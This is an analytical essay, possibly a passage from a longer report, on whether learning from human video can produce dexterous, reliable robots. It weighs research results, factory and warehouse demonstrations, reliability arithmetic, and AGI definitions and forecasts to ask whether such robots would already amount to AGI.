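Joel Jang (2026), in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, argues that a model that accurately predicts how a cup tilts or a hand closes must have "internalized the underlying dynamics". Video of people covers nearly everything people do with objects. A model that could predict all of it would therefore capture how most of the physical world behaves, and a few hours of practice would connect the model to a robot's body. Jang, who works at Nvidia but writes in a personal capacity, calls the result "Physical AGI". He imagines training on 100 million hours of video, or about 150 human lifetimes.

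Jang's evidence comes from DreamZero, a model that predicts video and robot actions together. Robots using it attempted to untie shoelaces and iron clothes, which no robot in the training data had done. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or a different robot, without action labels, improved results by more than 42 percent in relative terms. He concedes that the robots attempt the right kind of movement but don't perform it accurately or reliably.

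DreamZero shows that some knowledge carries over from video to robots, but it doesn't show that accurate prediction requires understanding causes, since a model might predict most footage from patterns in how scenes unfold.

RoboJEPA gives another reason for doubt, because its results suggest that a system can become better at planning without a better grasp of physics. Zholus and colleagues first used the V-JEPA 2 encoder, but larger predictors often collapsed in training. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder worked, although it scored lower in published tests of intuitive physics (58.8 percent against 66.0). It was much better at judging depth and outlining objects, and the researchers suspect that this spatial detail matters more for scaling than features associated with physical understanding. The encoders also differ in size and training, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

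### Convincing video with the wrong physics

Some of Large Video Planner's videos showed a completed task with visible flaws, and other generators have similar problems. *RoboProbe* (2026) tested five of them for errors such as objects disappearing or passing through each other, and found that the pattern of errors varied between models. *WorldPhy* (2026) evaluated 13 world models on robot scenes and found shared weaknesses in modeling how contact causes movement and how objects support each other, both of which matter when someone takes a machine apart. Researchers have tried building physical laws or simulators into video models, but according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), this reduces the errors without eliminating them.

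A flawed video might still lead to the right action if the flaw is in an unimportant part of the picture. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of decisions directly, using regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out on average than the best one available. In one example, a sharp video showed a robot arm reaching its target, but the action failed in the real rollout. A blurred video with a faint second image of the arm led to the best action.

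Across the tests, picture quality did not identify good decisions. A check based on the model's prediction error and on how well its training data covered the possible actions identified them much better. In simulated tabletop pushing, decisions that passed the check had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

This is a problem for Jang's argument, because he treats the generated pixels as proof that a model has understood the task. It also means the flaws that *RoboProbe* and *WorldPhy* found do not by themselves show that a model is useless for planning.

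### Errors in long predictions

When a model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction starts from the last one, including its mistakes. Suppose every step adds an error e and multiplies the earlier error by k. After n steps, the total is

e × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

If k is 1.2, the error after ten steps is about 26 times e, and after 50 steps it is about 45,000 times e. If k is below 1, the error levels off.

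RoboJEPA ran into this problem when the arm had to reach around an appliance. Zholus and colleagues had trained the models to predict only two steps from their own output. Larger models were often no better at the task, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the researchers extended the predictions to ten steps in the last phase of training, prediction error fell and performance improved steadily with computing power. They also added sharper images in that phase, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the improvement.

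Looking again after every two movements also stops errors from building up, because each new plan starts from a real picture. This works well for moving a cup, where the robot can correct a bad movement. It helps less when an early choice matters much later. For instance, a technician may have to remove a panel to reach the pump behind it, and a planner that looks only five movements ahead cannot connect removing the panel with reaching the pump. Jang thinks better models could predict hours of video, but he calls coherence over days or weeks an open research question.

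### The actions nobody took

Another objection is that video shows only what people did. *Scaling Blind*, an essay from July 2026, points out that footage of someone grasping an object never shows what would have happened if they had grasped it an inch to the left. A planner needs to make exactly this comparison. In symbols, passive video teaches a model

P(outcome | scene),

given what people usually do in that scene, whereas planning requires

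P(outcome | scene, the robot does a)

for every action a that the robot might choose.

Suppose technicians always close a gas valve before they open a chamber. Footage of their work is equally consistent with a model in which opening the chamber with the valve open is harmless and a model in which it is disastrous. More footage of technicians closing the valve first would not show which model is right, no matter how much was collected.

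Video does contain some alternatives, so the objection is too strong if it means there are none. In a large collection, somebody probably grasps the object an inch to the left, and many videos show accidents. But people often choose their actions for reasons the video doesn't show. If they push harder on heavy boxes, a model might learn that pushing harder makes boxes move more slowly. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) acknowledges that its video model, like similar ones, learns correlations between interacting objects, not causes. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds that video often doesn't specify which action caused a change. The latent actions used in human-video training are meant to fill this gap by encoding what changed, but they don't record what else could have happened.

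Experiments support the objection when a robot has to compare actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, describe models that predict believable futures but fail to distinguish between actions with different consequences. Across five types of model, their measure of how well a model separates these consequences correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher. They tested only these five types and trained every model from scratch, so the result may not hold for large video models.

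Kim and colleagues worked out how many new recordings a model needs when an action is rare in its training data. In simplified notation, the number is

d = n × (1 / (K × M) − p),

or zero if the result is negative. There are n clips and K possible actions, p is the share of the time that people took the action in that scene, and M limits how much extra weight training can give to rare clips. With 10,000 clips, 10 actions and a limit of 10, an action that nobody took needs 100 new recordings. More footage of the same behaviour leaves p at zero, so it can't close the gap.

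A robot can fill a gap in its training data by trying the missing actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its system made more plausible video predictions of how robots affect objects after training on a wider range of interactions, with feedback from a model that scored the videos. When something blocked the camera's view, though, the system could still produce or reward interactions that looked right but were physically wrong.

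Simple tasks may need little robot data, as V-JEPA 2's 62 hours suggest. *Scaling Blind* also considers the reply that video might provide general knowledge and robot data the rest. If so, robots should need less of their own data as the amount of video grows, as they did in *Open-HumanWAM*'s simulated tests. But the essay also cites EgoVerse, a study in which scaling up varied human video brought no improvement until the researchers added about two hours of matching human and robot recordings.

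Large Video Planner partly avoids the problem because it doesn't compare actions. It generates a video of one successful attempt and copies it, which can be enough when the job has a usual method. Its results give good reason to reject the essay's suggestion that a video generator has no skill at handling objects. Copying is less useful when the usual method has failed and the robot has to choose between, say, forcing a stuck bolt and removing the part around it. A robot could learn the difference by trying both, preferably on spare parts at a bench.

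## What video leaves out: touch, force and reliability

Video shows where a person's hand goes but not how hard it presses. A robot needs to control force to seat a seal or start a screw, and some roboticists doubt that it could learn this from video. The strongest results of 2026 came from robots that learned from more than video, and the most reliable robots repeated a few narrow jobs in places set up for them.

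### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, argued against training robots on video in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He was responding to Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots. Tesla had begun filming workers with five cameras on a helmet and backpack, and Figure had announced that its robots would learn new skills from everyday first-person video.

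Learning from huge amounts of data has worked in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks argues that in each of these fields, engineers could build on older technology for recording what people hear, see or say. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so more video would not supply the missing touch data.

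Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles with several matches and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

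Brooks also thinks most projects are trying to teach robots the wrong thing. Their policies map what the robot senses now to its next movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to defend that choice to investors who prefer humanoids, but his evidence about touch comes from independent laboratories.

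The match experiment is also evidence against the strongest version of his argument, because the woman did light the match. She used her eyes and whatever she could still feel in the rest of her hand and arm. A factory might accept a robot that took four times as long if it could work all night. But she had learned to handle matches when she could still feel with her fingertips, and a model trained only on video has had no touch data to learn from.

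### Other sensors in place of skin

Robots do not have to sense the world as people do. Many self-driving cars measure distance with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. A robot could make up for its lack of skin with cameras in its hands, force sensors in its wrists and measurements of how hard each motor is working.

Robot makers are already adding touch sensors. AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a robot hand with camera-based touch sensors in its fingertips and more touch sensors in its palm. Figure has shown robots unscrewing bottle caps and pushing exact volumes from syringes using touch sensors and cameras in the hand, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts*. Figure is one of the two companies that Brooks criticised for relying on video, but its robots also use touch.

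The comparison with lidar is imperfect because eyes can also measure distance, though less precisely, whereas a camera outside the fingertip gives only indirect evidence of force, such as a soft object bulging. Even a robot with excellent sensors has to learn which movement should follow each reading. Video of people doesn't contain these readings, so the robot has to get them from its own practice or from people wearing instruments.

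Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built one such instrument. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers follow the person's, and its touch sensors record every contact. The person feels some of the resistance at the joints. Brooks thinks this improves on purely visual data but is still far from capturing everything a human hand senses.

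His argument is therefore stronger against video alone than against video combined with a smaller amount of touch data. It still matters for the second claim, because if touch data is essential, a company could collect any amount of video and still not have a robot that can fit a seal.

### Is the hand or the controller the limit?

Teleoperation can help show whether a robot's failures come from its body or from the model that controls it. If a skilled person can do a job by steering the robot, the body is good enough, and any failure under the model's control comes from the model. If the person can't, the cause is less clear, because the operator may be unable to feel what the robot is touching.

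By this test, robot bodies are already good enough for many jobs. In *SALA*'s gear-assembly test, for example, operators had recorded themselves doing the job with the same robot hands the model used, though the model sometimes failed at it. But researchers often discard failed demonstrations, so the recordings don't show how reliable the operators were.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says operators still get no force feedback from the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses from videos that they work to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to fit an O-ring. If an operator failed to fit one, we couldn't tell from the failure whether the robot needed a better hand or the operator needed a better connection to it.

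A successful test would also not show that the robot hand is durable, since an operator might fit a seal with a hand that would break within a month. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work, where most robots still use parallel jaws or suction cups.

### Recording movements with a handheld gripper

People can also record robot data by holding the gripper themselves. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) is a handheld gripper with a camera whose view is roughly that of a robot's wrist camera. As a person picks things up with it, software calculates how the gripper moved and how far it opened. Like teleoperation, this produces pictures paired with movements, but it doesn't require a robot. The person can feel the object's weight and resistance through the handle, but the camera doesn't record them.

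The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used such grippers, along with head-mounted cameras, to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, offices, shops, industrial sites and outdoors. In July 2026, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, described a vision-language-action model trained on this data. They wrote each movement relative to the gripper's current position:

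a = T(now)⁻¹ × T(target)

Here T is the gripper's position and orientation. Moving the gripper forward five centimetres gives the same numbers whether a person or a robot carries it.

Another AI model labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what changed in the scene during short segments of each recording. The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from Xiaomi's own robots, so that it could control a robot and follow ordinary instructions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* is not an example of learning from video alone, because every hour of its gripper data included measured movements and it still needed thousands of hours of data from robots.

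The researchers trained models on different amounts of gripper data, up to about 20,000 hours, to see how much it helped. They then had a robot put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The model had practised all four tasks, but not in these rooms or with these objects. A model with about 5 billion parameters succeeded in 26 percent of attempts with no gripper data, 53 percent with an eighth of the data, 69 percent with half and 75 percent with all of it. With all of the data, a model with about 2 billion parameters succeeded in 61 percent of attempts, and one with about 10 billion succeeded in 79 percent.

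Guo and colleagues conclude that the amount of data is the main bottleneck, because adding data reduced prediction error more than enlarging the model did. The robot tests support this less clearly. Eight times as much data added 22 percentage points, or about 7 per doubling, while a model four times as large added 18 points, or about 9 per doubling. The last doubling of data added slightly more than the last doubling of model size (6 points compared with 4), but the team would need about 850 attempts with each model to distinguish a four-point gain from chance.

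They also call for more diverse data, but their tests varied only the amount. A larger share of the recordings probably also shows more homes and objects, so the results can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. *Open-HumanWAM* found that extra hours helped less when they showed nothing new, which is better evidence that variety matters.

In another test, the researchers trained the model on four new jobs, using an average of less than ten hours of data for each. It succeeded in 75 percent of 40 attempts, compared with 40 percent for π0.5 trained on the same data. It refilled a printer with paper in seven of ten attempts, while the better of two older models succeeded in two. The difference came from the control model, so on these jobs at least, the robot's body was capable of more than the older models achieved.

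Unfamiliar jobs remained much harder. On a benchmark of simulated kitchen work, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded in 80 percent of attempts at short tasks it had practised, 57 percent at longer ones, and 32 percent at longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The last figure is more than double the previous best of 15 percent, but too low for a robot working alone. On RoboDojo, it succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at precise tasks and 4 percent of attempts to follow open-ended instructions.

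### Eight robots on a tablet production line

The highest success rate a company reported for factory work in 2026 was far above these figures. From 23 to 28 June, eight AgiBot G2 robots worked on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology's factory in Nanchang, China, while AgiBot broadcast the work live. The G2 has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. For ten hours a day, the robots picked up tablets, checked them for defects, removed the faulty ones and carried materials, according to the Korean business magazine Hankyung. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 completed tasks, a success rate of 99.99 percent and a line output of 17,625.

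At that rate, the robots would have failed only six or seven times. But the rate comes from the company, whose announcement does not define success, identify an independent evaluator or report how often people intervened. The reported hours also differ. This announcement gives 64, while another AGIBOT release puts the livestream at about 100. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the work as continuous and "24/7", which would come to 144 hours over six days.

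Reports of earlier work at the same factory also differ. AGIBOT's website gave a success rate of "over 99%", while the version on the newswire AAP gave "over 99.9%". Over 64,828 tasks, 99 percent would mean about 650 failures and 99.9 percent about 65. Both versions mention "minimal human intervention" and less than 4 percent of time lost to stoppages, or up to 24 minutes in a ten-hour day. A success rate for individual tasks would not necessarily include that lost time.

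The work also needed preparation. AgiBot says it added the robots to the line within 36 hours, but a Longcheer manager said the integration took four months, according to Our Today's *chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks*. The 36 hours may cover only the final installation.

The tablets were real products, although Zhang (2026) calls the livestream a trial in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. If robots like these already earn more than they cost, Brooks's forecast of more than ten years looks too pessimistic, at least for wheeled robots doing simple handling jobs. AgiBot's announcement gives no costs, so it doesn't show whether they do.

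### Sorting parcels for 200 hours

About a month earlier, Figure had broadcast three humanoids taking turns at a conveyor belt, picking up parcels and putting them down with the barcode facing the belt. When one robot's battery ran low, it walked to a charger and another took over. In 200 hours they handled 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to Hankyung.

This was a demonstration rather than a paid job. Figure ran it at its own headquarters in San Jose, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as claiming more than 24 hours of autonomous operation "without failure". But Hankyung reports that the robots made frequent mistakes at first and became steadier later. Both accounts could be true if Adcock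 counted only stoppages as failures. The total of 249,560 counts parcels handled, some of which may have ended up the wrong way round.

Figure also says that a stuck robot can reset itself and that a faulty one can leave so that another takes its place (Humanoid.guide, *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*). These features could keep a conveyor running for days even if individual robots often failed.

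### The arithmetic of long jobs

Sorting 249,560 parcels is a very long run of short jobs, and one misplaced parcel does not spoil the next. In a repair, by contrast, each step usually depends on the ones before it. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

S = pⁿ.

With 100 steps at 99 percent each, S is 37 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it is 99 percent.

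A robot that notices a failed step and puts it right can do much better. Let q be the chance that a step fails and r the share of failures from which the robot recovers. Then

S = (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ.

If each step fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of finishing the job is:

| Failures the robot recovers from | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
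| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that gets 99 percent of steps right and recovers from 99 percent of its failures does as well as one that gets 99.99 percent right and never recovers. Recovery may be easier to achieve. Robots can pick up a dropped towel and try again, and they can learn to do this without a perfect grip.

To recover from a failure, a robot has to notice it and must not have broken anything. Both are harder in jobs that depend on force. A pinched seal can look the same as a good one, and retrying won't fix a stripped thread. Touch therefore improves reliability by helping the robot both avoid mistakes and detect them. In *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) put driving a screw onto its correct threads in their highest category of difficulty, which they described as still in research.

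Warehouse robots show why a robot needs to be able to recover from failures. Between 2015 and 2022, several companies trained robot arms to pick items from bins and reached 99 percent success, which often wasn't enough. Going from 99 to 99.99 percent was almost as hard as reaching 99 percent, and unfamiliar items kept lowering the rate. In early systems, about 40 percent of failed picks needed a person to step in, and restarting took around six minutes.

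At the speed of Figure's parcel run, a system with those problems and a 99 percent success rate would need help about five times per hour of work, adding half an hour of stoppages to each hour. At 99.99 percent, it would need help about once every 20 hours.

### Reliability on one job and competence at new ones

AgiBot's result and the 32 percent that *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* achieved on new combinations of skills measure different abilities. On a production line, engineers can keep the lighting, the position of each tablet and the order of the work constant, then correct the system whenever it fails, until the robot has encountered nearly every situation likely to arise. Engineers can do none of this preparation for unplanned repairs.

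High reliability is also hard to prove for rare jobs. If a robot completes n attempts without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. AgiBot's robots did more than twice that many tasks in six days. But in the hypothetical fab with 1,000 machines that each need attention every three months, robots would do only 4,000 maintenance jobs a year, so the same proof would take seven and a half years. Fabs could shorten this by pooling their records or practising on spare machines, but only for faults they already know about.

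Self-driving cars also took a long time to become reliable. A robotics expert told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but that the expert couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Recent demonstrations have still led the expert to cut their forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. Six years would be much sooner than Brooks's forecast suggests, but a useful home robot might still be far from able to repair an etching machine.

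## Whether capable robots would already be AGI

Suppose engineers solved the problems of touch and reliability, mainly by training on more video, so that robots could do the manual work of the hardware pipeline. The second claim is that the model controlling those robots would already be AGI. This might be true by definition, if AGI just means a system with such abilities. It might also be true because the work requires general intelligence, or because any training method good enough to produce these robots would also produce general intelligence.

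Under most definitions, skill at manual work is not enough for AGI. The argument from ability is stronger, but it applies to the whole system that runs the pipeline, and a robot in that system can leave most of the planning to a separate language model. As for training methods, robots and language models have developed at very different speeds.

### Definitions with and without physical work

Imagine a robot that can do any repair or installation a skilled fab technician can do, in any fab and at the technician's speed. It follows instructions and can describe what it is doing, but it knows no more law, mathematics or programming than most technicians do.

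One test of AGI that involves a robot comes from a forecasting website. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), people predict when a single software system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it
- control a robot that builds a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people
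- answer questions from many fields with an average accuracy of at least 90 percent
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each

The imagined robot would build the car but fail the other requirements. Building the car is also much easier than most repairs in a fab. The kit comes with instructions, and a single successful demonstration is enough, so a robot that succeeded once in ten attempts could still pass.

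Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the terms in full. The system must be "unified", which rules out a collection of specialised parts. For example, it should be able to name objects and report its progress while it builds the car. Many of today's robots combine a language model with a smaller model for movement, so someone would have to decide whether they count as unified. The terms allow the question's author and two AI experts to decide by majority vote.

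Manifold's copy has an older version of the question-answering test, which required 75 percent accuracy in every subject as well as a minimum average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, lists only the average requirement. A system could now pass despite being weak in a few subjects, but the imagined robot would be weak in most subjects.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system with no body could meet this definition, and the imagined robot would fail it regardless of its manual skill.

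METR has collected several other definitions. One from 1997 covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework has five levels, all based on non-physical tasks, and the lowest requires AI only to match unskilled people. With *A Definition of AGI* and *Physical AI* added, the results for the imagined robot are:

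| Definition | Does manual work count? | Would the robot qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 definition | Yes | Only for technicians' work, so no |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, as part of all valuable work | No, it matches people at one part of that work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | No | At the lowest level at most, because it understands language |
| Metaculus | Yes, in one test of four | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | No |
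| *A Definition of AGI* | No | No |
| *Physical AI* | Yes, it is the main point | Probably |

Only the last definition, which is of "physical AGI", makes skill at physical work nearly sufficient. The second claim's third premise, that a system matching people across a very wide range of tasks is AGI, therefore needs a restriction, since the imagined robot's tasks vary widely but are all manual.

The forecasts for these definitions are about 18 years apart. In March 2026, the estimate in Longterm Wiki's copy, for the definition with a robot, was September 2032. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a median year of 2050. The definition with a robot has the earlier date, which suggests that forecasters don't think robots are the hardest part of AGI. Different people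 made the forecasts, so the comparison is rough. The likely reason for the gap is that outperforming top professionals in every office job is much harder than passing an exam and building a model car.

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios do include robots. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the survey's slowest scenario for 2030, in which machines handle wafers in fabs, as they already do. In the "rapid" scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's forecasts of rapid AI progress may therefore include capable robots even when its forecasts of AGI do not.

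### Abilities the pipeline would demand

When a pump fails, someone has to work out why, decide which parts to remove first and change the plan if a bolt won't turn. Quartz mines, substations and lens factories each have their own faults, and many will be new to whoever has to fix them. Machines that handled all of this without people would have to diagnose problems, make plans and learn unfamiliar jobs, which are much the same abilities people mean by general intelligence.

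In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra takes this reasoning further by considering the point at which AI and robots reach supremacy in AI production, meaning that removing the people would raise output. She argues that machines would need such a diverse range of physical and scientific skills to get there that they would also beat people at practically any physical contest with a goal clear enough for an alien to judge whether someone had achieved it. Her examples include mining ore, sending something into space and terraforming a planet.

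This step is plausible because the pipeline includes so much of heavy industry. Machines that outdid people at mining, chemistry, optics and construction would have few kinds of physical work left to learn. But full automation requires only that machines produce something without people (adequacy), not that they outdo people (supremacy), and Cotra places supremacy well past the point where AI could barely sustain itself. Near that point, robots might ruin many parts and work far more slowly than technicians but still keep a few fabs going.

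All of her contests also have physical outcomes. To win them, the machines would need to be excellent at engineering and science, which cover a lot of mental work. They might still be worse than a good teacher or lawyer, in which case they would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test. That gap might not last long, since AI able to learn chip manufacturing could presumably learn law.

A bigger problem for the second claim is that Cotra's conclusion is about AI systems and robots together. It would still hold if separate AI systems did all the science and planning and the robots only followed instructions.

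### A robot that has to be told what to do

Under the first claim, robots must be able to do most manual tasks, but someone or something else could do the thinking. A language model in a datacentre might diagnose a worn seal from a failed pump's readings, then send a robot instructions to close a valve, remove a panel and fit a new seal. If a bolt were stuck, the robot would report this and wait for a new plan. Human workers would have the same role if AI directed them through an earpiece.

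Researchers have already built simple versions of this arrangement. *SkillWeaver* (2026) describes SayCan, which chooses from a fixed list of robot skills, and TidyBot, which uses a language model to make household decisions.

*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) describes how many newer robots divide the work between a planning layer and an action layer. A few times a second, the planning layer interprets the scene and decides what to do. The action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second, following the latest plan until the next one arrives. Because the planning layer can tolerate a short delay, it can run in a datacentre.

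The action layer still needs considerable ability of its own. If a screw starts to go in crooked, the robot has to ease off before the planner has received the next picture. It also has to handle unfamiliar parts well, but that doesn't seem to require human-level general intelligence. A monkey can peel a fruit it has never seen, though it could not plan the repair of a pump.

Fully automating AI hardware production could require robots like these even if they were not AGI. The robot's model might learn from video how to turn screws and seat seals without learning why pumps fail. The planner and the robot together might count as AGI if they could organise the work at every stage of the pipeline, but the planner would then supply most of the general ability, which it could have learned from text.

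General-purpose robots do need some planning ability. Chiam and colleagues point out that a robot that repeats one job needs little planning, while open-ended tasks need a large model that can reason. This supports the second claim's premise about planning and recovering from mistakes, but not the idea that one model trained on video would do both.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has a more ambitious goal. In September 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that robotics essentially encompasses all AI technology, and that he hoped a truly general robot could do "a large chunk of what people can do". He imagines giving a household robot one set of instructions and leaving it to work for six months or a year. It would cook dinner by six, do the laundry on Saturdays and check every Monday what it should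 buy. If someone asked for an unfamiliar salad, it would look up the recipe and get the ingredients.

A robot that could run a house by itself would come much closer to AGI than one that waits for orders, because it would have to keep learning and use common sense. Levine's median estimate was that such a robot was five years away. Patel inferred that such robots could also do most blue-collar work, but Levine did not go that far. He expects robots to start with a narrow range of jobs and take on more as they improve, with people working beside them, and he declined to estimate what share of physical work they could do in five years. If he is right about this, robots could be doing much useful work long before anyone considers them AGI.

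### Would one training method produce both?

Even if the model that controls a robot is not AGI, the method used to build it might lead to AGI. When Eric Jang led AI work at the robot maker 1X, he forecast that robotic and disembodied AGI would arrive together, on the grounds that both face the same engineering problems. For example, a robot has to judge whether it can do a task, much as a language model has to judge whether it can answer a question. Both would benefit from predicting the results of their actions and learning from experience. Language models that order taxis or serve customers also have to deal with events outside their control, as robots do.

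In 2024, Jang considered the hardware ready and thought that published research already contained all the necessary pieces. More than two years later, language models can do months of software work, while robots still fail at most tasks that nobody has shown them. Jang could still turn out to be right about when the two kinds of AGI arrive, but so far robots are well behind language models, even though the two fields share engineering problems.

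Feedback is one likely reason. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that trial and error is much easier with text than with robots, and that mistakes do less damage. A language model can attempt a maths problem thousands of times inside a computer, whereas a robot needs time for each attempt and may break something.

The training data also differ. A language model learns from text and produces text, whereas video does not record the forces and motor commands that a robot has to produce. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) notes that most large models learned from internet data that did not come from physical interaction, and lists data scarcity, safety and real-time operation among the remaining barriers to using them in robots.

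### Levine on substitutes for robot data

Levine developed this point in an essay called "Sporks of AGI". He compares substitutes for robot data to sporks, which serve as both spoon and fork but do neither job very well. These substitutes include simulation, video of people and recordings from handheld grippers.

Each substitute for robot data resembles a robot's experience in some ways but not others, so engineers have to decide how the two correspond, for example how a person's fingers map to a gripper. That choice limits what the robot can learn. A more capable model is also better at telling the substitute from real robot data, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over to the robot. Engineers could hide the differences from the model, but this would weaken it. On this view, substitutes can supplement robot data but can't replace it.

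If Levine is right, video alone will not produce capable robots, and the second claim assumes a situation that won't arise. *Open-HumanWAM* gives him some support, since an hour of robot data raised success on new tasks far more than an hour of human video did. But there is also evidence against the idea that better models separate the two kinds of data. When researchers trained robot models on more varied data, the models began to represent human and robot recordings more similarly, though no one had designed them to.

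Readers of the essay disagreed about how much real experience a robot needs. One compared robot training to tennis, where players can develop most of their skill through drills and then adapt to strong opponents. Another had watched many videos of Roger Federer but still couldn't play like a professional, perhaps because the videos don't show what Federer senses.

Companies are trying all the options. Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that start-ups were filming people at work, hiring operators to steer robots in factories and homes, and fitting workers with gloves or exoskeletons that make them move like robots. Levine still emphasised real-world data in a May 2026 interview on the podcast Automated, arguing that robots have to improve through use.

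### Where a robot's general ability comes from

Most leading robot models have roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters, according to Chiam and colleagues. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has 5 billion, and NVIDIA's DreamZero has 14 billion. The largest language models have trillions, more than 70 times as many as DreamZero.

Robot models are small partly because of hardware limits. A robot has to react before the scene changes, and its maker has to pay for a computer for every robot. DreamZero needs two datacentre GPUs to choose actions about seven times a second. One such GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, and a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, so a single GPU would drain it in about an hour and a half. The small size of robot models therefore doesn't show that physical work needs little intelligence.

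Robots could use larger models by sharing computers. Chiam and colleagues found that one newer GPU could run DreamZero for seven robots. Each answer covered the next 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99 percent arrived within 1.16 seconds. But they had simplified the model to make it faster and did not check whether the robots would still do their tasks well.

Robots already get much of their general knowledge from models trained on text and images. According to TWIML AI's *π0*, Physical Intelligence's first model joined a vision-language model to a separate module that produced movements. Researchers at the RAI Institute say vision-language models can recognise objects and reason about what must be true before and after a task. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, treats general data mainly as a way to give robots the perception and planning they need before they can learn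 movements efficiently.

Levine gave a simple example of this knowledge. Given a description of a "slippery floor" sign, a language model can guess what might happen to someone who walks there, so a robot with that model doesn't need to learn this by falling. If such robots eventually did most manual work, their success would owe a lot to language training, and crediting it to video would be misleading.

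Nobody yet knows how much training on physical work improves a model's other abilities. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, add video of people at work for only one of them, and compare their results in mathematics, programming and written fault diagnosis. Both models would need the same total computing power, because otherwise extra training might explain any gain. The 2026 studies of human video measured predicted movements and success at physical tasks, so they don't answer this question.

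The closest evidence is the *Open-HumanWAM* model's poor score on RoboDojo, where some tasks need memory or arithmetic. This evidence is weak, because a model designed for reasoning might have learned more from the same video.

The second claim would look much stronger if a robot trained almost entirely on video learned to diagnose and repair machines it had never seen. That would mean the robot had learned from video how to reason about causes and make plans, and those abilities might well extend beyond physical work.

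### If AGI comes before capable robots

AI might instead master office work and research first and then solve robotics, which is roughly the order Cotra expects. If the definition of AGI excludes physical work, AGI would then exist before the pipeline ran without people, even though the robots themselves were not AGI.

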